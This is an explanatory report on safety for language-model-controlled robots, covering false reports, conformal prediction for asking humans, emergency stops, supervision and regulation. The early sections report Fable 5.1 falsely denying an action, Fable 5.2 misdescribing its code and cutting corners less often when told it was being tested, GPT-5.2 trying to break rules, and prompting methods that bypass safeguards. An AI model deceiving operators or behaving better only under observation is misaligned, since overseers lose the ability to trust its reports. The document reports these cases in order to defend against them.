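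GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since replaced the two language models as their makers' latest. Both new models avoided shooting anyone in the delivery test, which is encouraging. But they were told to make a delivery, not to cause harm, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to RoboHarm's instructions.

### When the model's report is wrong

An operator who can't see the robot may learn what it did mainly from the model's report. When GPT-6 Astra reported that it had stood an egg upright and the egg was lying on its side, it may have made an honest mistake in reading the image. Fable 5.1's denials about the office were worse, because the model knew or suspected that they were false. The operator receives a similarly confident report in both cases.

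False reports also occur in work that involves no camera. peralice (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Fable 5.2 misdescribed its own solutions to programming tasks. The numbers it reported using differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did. The reports were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the grading software was wrong. Better perception alone is therefore unlikely to make a robot's reports reliable.

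In the same tests, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on programming tasks. If robots behave similarly, a trial in an obviously staged room could make a model look better behaved than it will be on the job.

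Operators can protect themselves by checking the model's reports against records it did not write. A robot's navigation software estimates its position, so a simple program could compare the robot's path with the office's boundaries on the map. The result would still depend on an accurate map and position estimate, but not on whether the model's report is true. Gorpynich's drone had a similar safeguard against false reports of success.

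Asking the model to include its doubts in each report could help when it is honestly uncertain. It would help less with a model that denies something it already suspects, as Fable 5.1 did in the office. The operator should also keep the camera images, because someone may later need to find out what the robot could see when it acted.

### What written safety instructions can do

Adding safety instructions to a prompt sometimes helps. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) examined models that received images and instructions and replied with the forces and twists a robot should apply. This prompting method allowed a wide range of movements but also bypassed the models' usual safeguards, so they responded to violent requests. Simple written safety guidance restored the safeguards.

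The guidance also blocked helpful actions that needed force. This could be a serious problem at a disaster site, where a robot might have to force open a jammed door or drag debris off someone's legs. A general instruction to avoid forceful contact could make the robot refuse the job it was sent to do. An operator would do better to specify what the robot may push or pull, how much force it may use, and which actions near people need approval.

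Written instructions can also supply a fact that the model might miss in an image. If an operator knows that a shelf holds pressurised canisters, the prompt can say so and tell the robot to keep them away from heat. Such a warning may help, because the Claude models in the paired study nearly always behaved well when the danger was described in text. It still needs testing on the robot in question, since the study used complete written scenarios, not single warnings added to a stream of camera images.

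No instruction helps much with a danger that neither the operator nor the model has identified. Suppose Haiku 5.5's prompt contained the rule "Never give a sharp object to a child". The rule might make the model check objects more carefully, but if it still misidentified a knife as a spoon, it could fail to apply the rule and hand over the knife. Outdoors, a model may have even less reliable information about its surroundings. SPINE's detector, for example, labelled a puddle as a construction worker.

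A model can also have the right facts and try to break the rule anyway, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did on ROSClaw. A low error rate may not be enough for a robot that moves constantly. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. If a written rule prevented nine in ten of those mistakes, ten a day would remain.

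Dangerous jobs need barriers that work even when the model is wrong. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Popular AI similarly recommends limits on movement, with separate controls over what the model is allowed to do. RoboGuard adds a check on the robot's plan.

These barriers protect against different things. A cap on an arm's speed or force works without recognising anyone, whereas a zone around people works only if a sensor detects them. Neither would necessarily stop a robot from bringing a toddler a knife or pouring the wrong chemicals together, because it can do either with slow, gentle movements and without touching anyone.

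For hazards like these, the best safeguard is often to limit what the robot can reach. Before the robot starts work, someone can lock away the knives and move incompatible chemicals to a separate room. That may be impossible at a disaster site, but the team can still choose which tools to attach, such as leaving the cutting tool off a robot sent only to take photographs.

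## When the robot should ask a person

When a team can't remove every hazard in advance, it can have the robot check with someone before acting. A robot that never asks has to guess whenever an instruction is unclear, but asking before every step saves little labour and adds to the operator's workload. The robot therefore needs a rule for when to ask, based partly on what information is missing.

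### What a question can settle

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gives the example of the instruction "Move the bottle next to the plate" in a scene with two similar bottles. No camera can show which bottle the operator means, so the robot has to ask. If the operator instead asks for the disinfectant and both labels face the wall, the instruction is clear and the robot only needs a better view.

*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a system that chooses between looking again and asking a person. Liu and Yang tested it and three other methods on a robot arm with a camera on its hand, running each method once in nine tabletop scenes. Their system found the right object in all nine. In six scenes it asked no questions and moved the camera until it could read a label, see a hidden surface or find an object that had been out of view, though one scene took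 16 extra views. Two methods that asked questions but never moved the camera succeeded in seven scenes. They failed when the requested medicine was out of view, because they considered only objects the camera could already see. A method that neither looked again nor asked succeeded in two.

Some actions need approval even when the instruction and the robot's view are clear. Suppose an operator types "open valve 3" and the robot is standing in front of a valve with that label. The model may be 99% confident that it should open the valve, but this doesn't mean the operator has the authority to order it or that nobody is working on the pipe. A designer can list such commands in advance and have conventional software hold each one until an authorised person approves it, regardless of the model's confidence.

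### How KnowNo sets the threshold

The best-known method for handling ambiguous instructions is KnowNo, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model first writes four possible next actions. Software labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick a letter, and the software reads the probability the model assigns to each letter.

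These probabilities can be badly overconfident. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses earlier cases with known answers, called calibration cases, to set a threshold. Each calibration case gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct action.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the operator accepts a 10% error rate. The cut-off is the score at this position when the scores run from smallest to largest:

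(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90

If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. In a simplified case with four options, the result might be:

| Option | Probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 | Yes |
| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.10 | No |
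| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If only one had remained, the robot would have acted without asking.

The method works because a new case that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the cut-off, in which case the correct action is among the options kept. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model produces higher scores, which raise the cut-off, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

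The 10% error rate is an average over all cases, including those in which a person helps. If the robot asks in 67 cases out of 100 and all ten errors fall among the other 33, it is wrong about 30% of the time when it acts alone. The error rate also depends on which calibration cases the team collected. With 99 calibration cases, the true rate of keeping the correct action will usually be between about 83% and 95%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off to allow for this.

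The chance of a miss grows with the number of steps in a mission, just as the chance of a failed step does. With 90% coverage at each of ten independent steps, the chance of at least one miss is about 65%, as *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026) notes. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration mission by the step where the model gave the correct action its lowest probability. A cut-off low enough to include the correct action at that step also includes it at every other step.

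### What happened on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which were in the prompt. They also tested it on a wheeled robot with an arm in an office kitchen. The table compares KnowNo with a robot that always took the most probable option. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
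|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75 | 76 | 74 | 58 (of steps) |
| Sorting, never asking | none | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85 | 87 | 76 | 67 (of tasks) |
| Kitchen, never asking | none | 62 | 51 | 0 |

Asking helped a great deal, but the robot asked very often. In the sorting test, it needed help at least once in 92% of the 50 trials. The researchers had made many of the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so the robot would probably ask less often in ordinary work. A simpler method kept adding options until their probabilities reached a set total. When the researchers tuned it to plan as accurately as KnowNo, it asked even more, at 72% of the sorting steps and in 81% of the kitchen tasks.

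In the kitchen, KnowNo met its 85% target for plans but not for completed tasks, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the arm carries out every correct plan and that the text describing the scene includes everything relevant. If the object detector had missed the plastic bowl, the model might have had only the metal one to choose from and not asked for help.

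The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly, and whether they do depends partly on the question. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, warn that hard questions can lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and then to more questions. Their system considers both how easily a person can answer a question and how many objects the answer would rule out. In one of Liu and Yang's scenes, a robot asked whether the person meant "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". The person gave the name of the medicine, and the robot repeated the question.

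### When the new site is different

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, and a robot in a rapidly changing deployment will often meet cases that don't. For example, the guarantee doesn't cover a flooded substation if the threshold was calibrated in a dry one.

In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) measured this for models that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. Like KnowNo, their method gives each calibration route one score, based on its worst step. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes on which the method kept the correct action at every step was, on average, within 0.2 percentage points of the target. The share fell below the target in buildings that were not in the calibration data.

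A robot's own behaviour can also change the mix of cases. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a controller that replans sooner when its uncertainty is high. Its uncertainty should have exceeded the threshold in 10% of cases, but did so in 15.6% on a fixed schedule. The rate rose to 33.3% when the controller chose its own times, because it checked most often in difficult situations. A robot that asked a person whenever its uncertainty exceeded the threshold would interrupt far more often than planned.

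Changing the model can also make the threshold unreliable. *Continual Calibration* (2026) found that training a small Llama model further on programming tasks reduced coverage by 25 percentage points with the old threshold. Recalibrating on 200 stored cases reduced the loss to 2 points. Ren and colleagues recalibrated KnowNo for GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The robot still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it had to ask in 86% of the kitchen tasks instead of 67%.

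Recalibrating at each new site would be the most direct fix, but labelling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues an hour and a half for one-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. A strict error target also needs more cases. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) explains that *n* cases cannot support an error target below 1/(*n* + 1). With 99 cases, that limit is 1%, and for any stricter target the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time.

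The same paper recommends giving more weight to the calibration cases that are most typical of the new site. This requires an estimate of how common each kind of case will be there, which a rescue team is unlikely to have. Including some examples of each important situation may be enough. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a warning system missed many more unsafe runs when its data contained none that began in one half of a room. When a quarter of the data came from that half, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target even as the mix changed. A team could therefore add flooded and smoke-filled scenes in advance without guessing how often they will occur.

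Another fix is to update the threshold for asking while the robot works. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) uses each answer from a person to adjust the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty, which affects when it next asks. This works better for gradual changes than in the first minutes at an unfamiliar site, when the robot has few answers to learn from.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) instead aims to reduce the number of questions. It fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter model to give less probability to wrong actions that would otherwise stay in the set. Before fine-tuning, the model had to ask at every step to meet a 95% target. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and CoFineLLM reduced it to 9.7%. With CoFineLLM, about half of the missions still needed at least one answer.

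They then kept the threshold and changed the objects and the size of the map. Across 80 missions, the model asked for help at 6% of steps and, with that help, produced a correct plan in 98.1% of missions. The threshold still worked after this change, but the tasks were of the same four types and took place on a small grid. The result is encouraging for a similar site, but it is little evidence of how well the threshold would work in a collapsed building.

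### Whether current models supply usable probabilities

KnowNo needs the probability of each letter, and many current commercial models don't return it. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the open-weight Gemma 4, each with and without a short reasoning step. Only Gemma 4 without reasoning returned usable probabilities.

Software can ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers, but the answer may not be reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best at judging its own accuracy, and several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its confidence accordingly. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a good estimate of their accuracy, but that their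 stated confidence is only weakly related to it. Commercial suppliers seldom give the access needed to read that activity.

Software can also ask the model the same question several times and count the answers. Derner did this ten times per instruction, and all ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model and setting. But Gemma 4 without reasoning unanimously classified 199 household test instructions as clear, and 38 of them were not, according to the study's labels. A threshold on the vote count can't separate correct unanimous votes from wrong ones, so it has to accept all of them or none. For two of the six combinations of model and setting, calibration led the robot to question every clear instruction.

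Derner's system, CATWAY, therefore combines the ten votes with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, impossible and risky the instruction is. From these it estimates the probability that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. It then uses a table of costs, which the operator can change:

| Robot's response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
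| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being unsafe. The expected costs are:

Carry it out: 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 20 = 2.0
Ask: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.1
Refuse: 0.90 × 4 + 0.10 × 0 = 3.6

The robot asks because asking has the lowest expected penalty. With these penalties, it would need to be about 95% sure that the instruction was clear before acting. If the instruction could only be clear or ambiguous, 83% would be enough. KnowNo counts fetching the wrong drink and microwaving a metal bowl as equal errors.

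CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions with any model, even when a scripted person insisted, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." But when Derner simply prompted the models to choose between acting, asking and refusing, they carried out an unsafe instruction only once in 852 decisions, so most of CATWAY's advantage came from avoiding other mistakes. CATWAY also carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt, and needed 11 model replies for each decision.

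Derner also applied a version of KnowNo's rule to the votes, calibrating it on household instructions and then using it unchanged for a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot. Its average cost there was almost identical to CATWAY's, so a threshold can apparently still work at a new site. However, the new instructions were easier for the models than the household ones, and the study tested decisions about written scenes without moving a robot.

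### Learning from a demonstration instead

A robot can sometimes work out what a vague instruction means from how a person performs the task. MIT's Masked IRL does this for robot arms. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put coffee on someone's desk during a video call without getting too close to the person or the laptop.

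In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), people guided a robot arm by hand and gave a short instruction such as "Stay away". A language model receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path curves around a laptop, the model can expand the instruction to "Stay away from the laptop".

A second language model then marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. The researchers use these marks to train a separate network that scores possible movements, so the robot can choose the one with the highest score. Training penalises the network if random changes to an irrelevant number, such as the table's height, alter the score. An earlier method without the marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well as Masked IRL. Masked IRL also matched people's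 preferences better than the alternatives in tests with demonstrations on a real arm.

The language model recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time in a test with only three possible objects. It gave an average of 1.12 interpretations per instruction, so it nearly always gave just one. A robot that asked a person only when the model gave more than one interpretation would have caught at most about half of the errors.

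Masked IRL suits a chore that a robot will repeat near people who have time to show it what they want. It is a poor fit for a site that nobody can enter, and unlike a prompt alone, it requires training a scoring network. Demonstrations also can't replace permission, because a worker who once guided the arm through opening a valve has shown the robot how to open it, but not whether it is safe to open today.

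## Supervising and stopping the robot

A robot that asks for help only when it is uncertain won't ask about a mistake its model fails to detect, so someone still has to supervise it. The operator can approve each plan before the robot moves, watch the robot and intervene, or review the records afterwards.

### Three ways to supervise

| Arrangement | What the operator must see | Time to act | Errors that get through |
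|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each plan | The commands, and the route or movement drawn on a current map or image | As long as the robot can safely wait | Map errors, later changes at the site, bad plans that the operator barely read |
| Watch and intervene | Live video, the robot's position and its next command | Usually seconds | Fast errors, errors out of view, errors that look normal |
| Review afterwards | Complete records of the mission | Hours or days, but only to prevent a repeat | Every error, the first time it happens |

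Approving a plan gives the operator the most time, but a list of commands isn't enough to judge the plan. The list may not show a dangerous route, as happened at the flooded substation. Approval also can't account for a person who steps onto the route a minute later.

An operator who is watching can respond to what happens, provided the picture is good. In the first Project Fetch run, the team with Claude built a steering program that showed live video from the robot. The other team's program, which Anthropic describes as much more awkward to use, showed only occasional still images. Some errors look normal on video, such as opening the wrong valve, which looks just like opening the right one.

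Review afterwards suits work in which a single error does little harm, such as photographing gauges in an empty building.

### The runaway robot dog

During the same run, the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team was sitting at a table less than five metres away. The robot followed the command, and the organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it damaged anything or hurt anyone. Claude had written much of the control program, but Anthropic attributes the mistake to the team's arithmetic.

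A person approving that command would have needed to see a distance, as in "forward five metres, table at four metres", because the problem is hard to spot in "one metre per second for five seconds". Software could have multiplied speed by time and rejected the command.

An observer has little time to stop a moving robot. Suppose the robot is four metres from the table and moving at one metre per second. If the observer takes 1.5 seconds to recognise the danger and another second to press a stop button, the robot will have covered 2.5 metres, leaving 1.5 metres in which to brake. If the stop command went through a language model with a 3.64-second reply time, GPT-4o's average in the SPINE tests, it would arrive after 6.14 seconds, more than two seconds after the robot had reached the table.

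The organiser was close by and the robot was small enough to grab, but a field team can't count on either. It is safer to make the robot move only while someone holds down a key. The software repeats the movement command several times a second, and the robot stops when the commands stop arriving. If each command expires after 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second travels at most 20 centimetres plus its braking distance after the operator lets go. This works for steering by hand, but a robot that runs on its own needs a separate stop control.

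### Why a stop control must bypass the language model

Delay and lost connections are two reasons to keep the model out of the stop control. The model could also misinterpret "stop", which might mean to freeze, to end the task, or to give up on the current target and try the next one. If the operator is stopping the robot because the model has misread the scene, the same model is poorly suited to decide whether a stop is necessary.

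The stop signal should travel from a button or a separate radio transmitter to the motor power or the low-level controller. The controller should then ignore every movement command until a person resets it. This matters particularly for a robot that replans after each step, because the model might otherwise receive a message that the robot had halted early and send a command to continue.

The model can also have its own stop command. After an emergency stop, the software should add the reason to the prompt, or the next plan may repeat the action that made the operator press the button.

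### What a safe stop means

Machinery engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine: cutting the power at once, braking under control and then cutting the power, and holding the machine still with the power on. The right choice depends on the machine and where it is.

A wheeled robot on level ground can usually brake and stay put, but on a slope it needs brakes that hold without power. A four-legged robot collapses if its motors lose power while it is standing, so it is usually better for it to lie down first. A humanoid that loses power might fall on someone. A robot arm could drop its load or, if its brakes lock, keep a person's hand trapped against a surface. A robot that stops on a railway crossing or in rising water is still unsafe.

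A drone in the air has no equivalent of switching off. With its motors stopped at a height of 20 metres, and ignoring air resistance, it would fall for:

√(2 × 20 / 9.81) ≈ 2.0 s

If a drone's motors are cut at a height of 20 metres, it will hit the ground at about 20 metres per second, or 71 kilometres an hour. Hovering is usually better, but it drains the battery and requires a reliable position estimate. Flying home can take the drone into an obstacle, and landing on the spot can put it in water or on a person. The team has to choose the order of these responses before take-off and program them into the autopilot. Cutting the motors should come last, for cases such as when a drone is flying towards a crowd and no other command can stop it.

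### Four flights with a drone team

*Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026 IEEE Aerospace Conference) describes a drone team that worked under this kind of supervision. The system, COLA, had an agent for each of three drones and a mission supervisor that divided up the search, all running on GPT-4o. The operator typed requests such as "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue", and the mission supervisor converted them into function calls. In this example, the calls would recall the yellow drone and give its waypoints to the blue one. Conventional autopilot software flew the aircraft.

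The drones took off vertically and cruised like aeroplanes. Each had its own safety pilot, who launched it manually, passed control to COLA at altitude and could take back control.

On the first flight, the handover and the search worked, but wind caused one drone to miss its last waypoint. The drone had to reach that waypoint before returning home, so it didn't start back and a person had to override the system. On the second flight, the mission supervisor declined to take control, reporting that the safety conditions were unmet. Ludwig and colleagues suspected an error in the reported altitude and adjusted the code, but the supervisor declined again on the third flight. They then revised the safety wording in the prompt, and the fourth flight went as planned. The agents also carried out the operator's unplanned request to bring one drone home early and reassign its waypoints.

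Ludwig and colleagues count the first and fourth flights as successes, with one exception. By their own criteria, which include returning without a pilot's help, only the fourth was a complete success for all three drones. The project needed an operator and three pilots for the three drones. That was prudent for a test, but it means the flights don't show that one person could safely manage three drones.

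### Who may change the prompt

The change before the fourth flight shows why the wording of safety instructions needs as much control as code. The new wording may have corrected a rule that was too strict, or it may have led the model to accept a real discrepancy in altitude. One good flight is consistent with either explanation. Ludwig and colleagues recommend fixed safety logic in conventional software, and a minimum altitude for the handover would be easy to add there.

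Teams could divide the right to edit by how much an edit can affect:

| What changes | Who may change it | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model, the command library or the standing limits | An engineer, with a second person's approval | The full set of missions and hostile requests, then a supervised trial |
| Site rules and the map | The site supervisor | Some plans that should pass and some that should fail |
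| The current task and news from the site | The operator | The next plan, before the robot moves |

An operator should be able to add a restriction immediately, because a corridor with a gas leak can't stay open while two engineers discuss it. Removing a restriction should take longer. Adding a warning can also backfire, as the one about the fallen cables could, so the operator still needs to read the robot's next plan.

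The robot also picks up text that nobody on the team wrote, from signs, documents and overheard speech. Software can label this text as an observation in the prompt, but the model may still follow instructions in it. The model should therefore be unable to change the plan checker or the list of permitted functions, whatever text it receives.

A useful log contains the exact prompt the model received. COLA filled in its prompt templates during the flight with the drones' state and the recent conversation, so a saved template alone would not show what led to a decision. Its interface let the operator open the full prompt and reply for each decision. The log should also record the model's version, the plan checker's result, the command sent to the robot, the robot's position and camera images, and every edit, approval, takeover and stop, with names and times.

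Logs also make retesting easier. Ludwig and colleagues replayed recorded prompts without flying, and used a second language model to grade the replies and write more test cases. A team could do this after every edit. But replay tests only the model's reply, and the live flights still produced problems that had not appeared in extensive simulation and replay.

### How many robots one person can supervise

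Researchers on human–robot interaction, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed a simple estimate in the early 2000s. If a robot can work alone for a time *A* and then needs an intervention lasting *B*, the maximum number of robots per operator is:

*N* = *A* / *B* + 1

With 60 seconds alone and 15 seconds per intervention:

60 / 15 + 1 = 5

While one robot works alone for 60 seconds, the operator has time to help four others. This estimate assumes that the robots need help in perfect rotation and that the operator never rests, looks up or takes time to work out what is going on.

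If all five robots need help at the same moment, the last one waits a minute. Ordinary random variation is enough to cause long waits. The table is based on the assumptions that the times vary randomly around the same averages (with an exponential distribution) and that the robots need help independently of each other.

| Robots | Chance that the operator is already busy | Average wait for help |
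|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 3 s |
| 3 | 38% | 7 s |
| 4 | 55% | 12 s |
| 5 | 69% | 19 s |

With five robots, the average wait is longer than the intervention. That may be acceptable if a waiting robot stands still in a safe place, but not if it is a drone with little battery left. In a 2008 study of operators supervising several drones, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators lost track of the situation and did not realise that a drone needed attention.

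Robots that share a language model are also likely to need help at the same time, because a bad sentence in their common prompt, an outage at the supplier or a cloud of smoke can affect all of them. A team should therefore plan for the worst case, in which every robot stops and waits safely, as well as for the average demand for help.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much attention existing systems need. In the Pennsylvania team's two long demonstrations, people drove the wheeled robot by hand for up to a tenth of the time and sent about 20 messages in 35 to 40 minutes. If each message took 15 seconds to write and check, the system needed someone's attention for up to a quarter of the time. That would limit one person to about four such systems, not counting time spent watching them.

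### Attention and trust

The best-known experiments on supervision are older than language models. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. Participants noticed far fewer of the system's failures when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. People whose only task was monitoring did not have this problem.

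As a prompted robot improves, its operator sees fewer failures and gets more other tasks, and both changes make the next failure easier to miss.

People can also trust a robot that has just performed badly. In a 2016 Georgia Tech experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot led people through a building that then filled with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed it in the apparent emergency instead of leaving the way they had come in, even though half had seen it navigate poorly minutes earlier. The robot did not use a language model, and the participants were following it rather than supervising it, but the result suggests that seeing a robot make a mistake does not always make people cautious under pressure.

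In one small observation from the COLA flights, which used a language-directed system, the operator kept repeating the command when the mission supervisor declined to take control. This had not happened in simulation. Ludwig and colleagues concluded that the system needed clearer confirmations and another way to take control. The operator should have a button that transfers control, so that they don't have to find the right wording in an emergency.

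An operator who takes over also has to understand the system. In Project Fetch, members of both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the robot's software library, but nobody tested this. Practising takeovers regularly would be a sensible precaution, particularly for operators whose software was written by a model.

### Whether to approve every plan

The case for approving every plan is that a person has time to catch the model's mistakes before the robot moves. The reviewer can also use information the model lacks, such as the ground-level images that engineers used to refine Claude's Mars route. And even the fastest operator can't undo some errors, such as opening the wrong valve.

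Human approval doesn't have to be slow. Claude Opus 4.7 was far faster than the human teams in Project Fetch, even though a researcher had to approve its commands. Ilie and colleagues don't say whether the researcher rejected any commands. SPINE queried its model only about eight times per mission, so spending 15 seconds to approve each query would add about two minutes to a mission.

Approvals take even longer for a robot whose model controls each movement. A job with 50 model replies would need over 12 minutes of approvals, and the scene might change during each one. Approval is too slow to use when the robot has to catch a falling object or avoid a pedestrian.

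The other objection is that approval becomes a formality. If 97% of plans are good, about six of every 200 will be bad. After dozens of good plans in a row, people tend to click "approve" without looking closely. This can be worse than having no approval step, because managers may remove other safeguards, thinking that someone is checking the plans.

The objections apply most strongly to approving every action in the same way. A team can instead approve a mission's limits once, including the area, the permitted commands and the duration, and have conventional software enforce them. The operator then approves individually only the few actions that are hard to undo, which leaves more time to read each request. To check whether operators are reading the requests, the team can occasionally submit plans that should be rejected, with the robot's motors disabled, and count how many are approved.

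### What the rules require

European and American rules cover stopping and supervising machines at length, but none of the main ones specifically addresses a robot whose behaviour can be changed with a sentence.

In the European Union, a robot sold in December 2026 comes under the Machinery Directive, which requires most machines to have an emergency stop and gives stop controls priority over start controls. The new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, reported that industry representatives had asked for a later date because many of the supporting technical standards were unfinished.

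Under the new regulation, autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that gives a supervisor an accurate view of their movement and warns of danger. They must not run when this function is off. Through it, the supervisor may only start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position. A text box for typing new tasks would presumably be a separate part of the system, whose risks the manufacturer also has to assess.

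The regulation has further requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Machine-learning systems of this kind need an outside assessment if they perform safety functions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). It is unclear whether a prompted robot qualifies. A person edits the prompt, and the edit doesn't change the model's parameters, so the behaviour is not obviously self-evolving. A robot that writes notes to itself and acts on them later fits the description better. The outside assessment may not apply to either robot if conventional software performs all the safety functions.

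The rule on "substantial modification" may matter more. It covers digital changes that the manufacturer did not plan for and that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to need new protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Telling an inspection robot to visit another gauge is unlikely to count, but telling it to push debris near people might.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people supervising a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. This requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated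 products.

The same regulation took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. When the Commission writes rules on AI safety components in aviation, including drones, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account.

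Whether a language model counts as a safety component is also debatable. The European Union's new definition covers parts meant to prevent harm, and the regulation's introduction excludes systems meant solely for automation or convenience from that group. A model that plans inspections would seem to be excluded too. But the definition also covers any part whose failure endangers people, which could include the model.

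ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot and the complete installation. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it excludes military, underwater and airborne robots, as well as service robots that the public can approach. It therefore doesn't cover much of the fieldwork where prompting is most attractive. Where it does apply, the emergency stop must override the robot's other controls, and the company that installs the robot must assess the risks of its particular use. A prompt fits this approach fairly well if it stays within the assessed tasks, tools and space, but a prompt that gives the robot a new kind of job calls for a new assessment.

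The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons, not unarmed robots. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and it calls for retesting after changes to a system to confirm that its safety features still work. The directive does not mention prompts, but a changed prompt could reasonably count as such a change.

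*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version. Draft defence bills in Congress also addressed the subject, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described their final passage as uncertain.

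Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse categories such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. Under the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select targets itself. Prompts make this confusion more serious because an operator could turn a semi-autonomous armed drone into an autonomous one without changing any code, if the drone accepted an instruction such as "engage any vehicle that matches this description".
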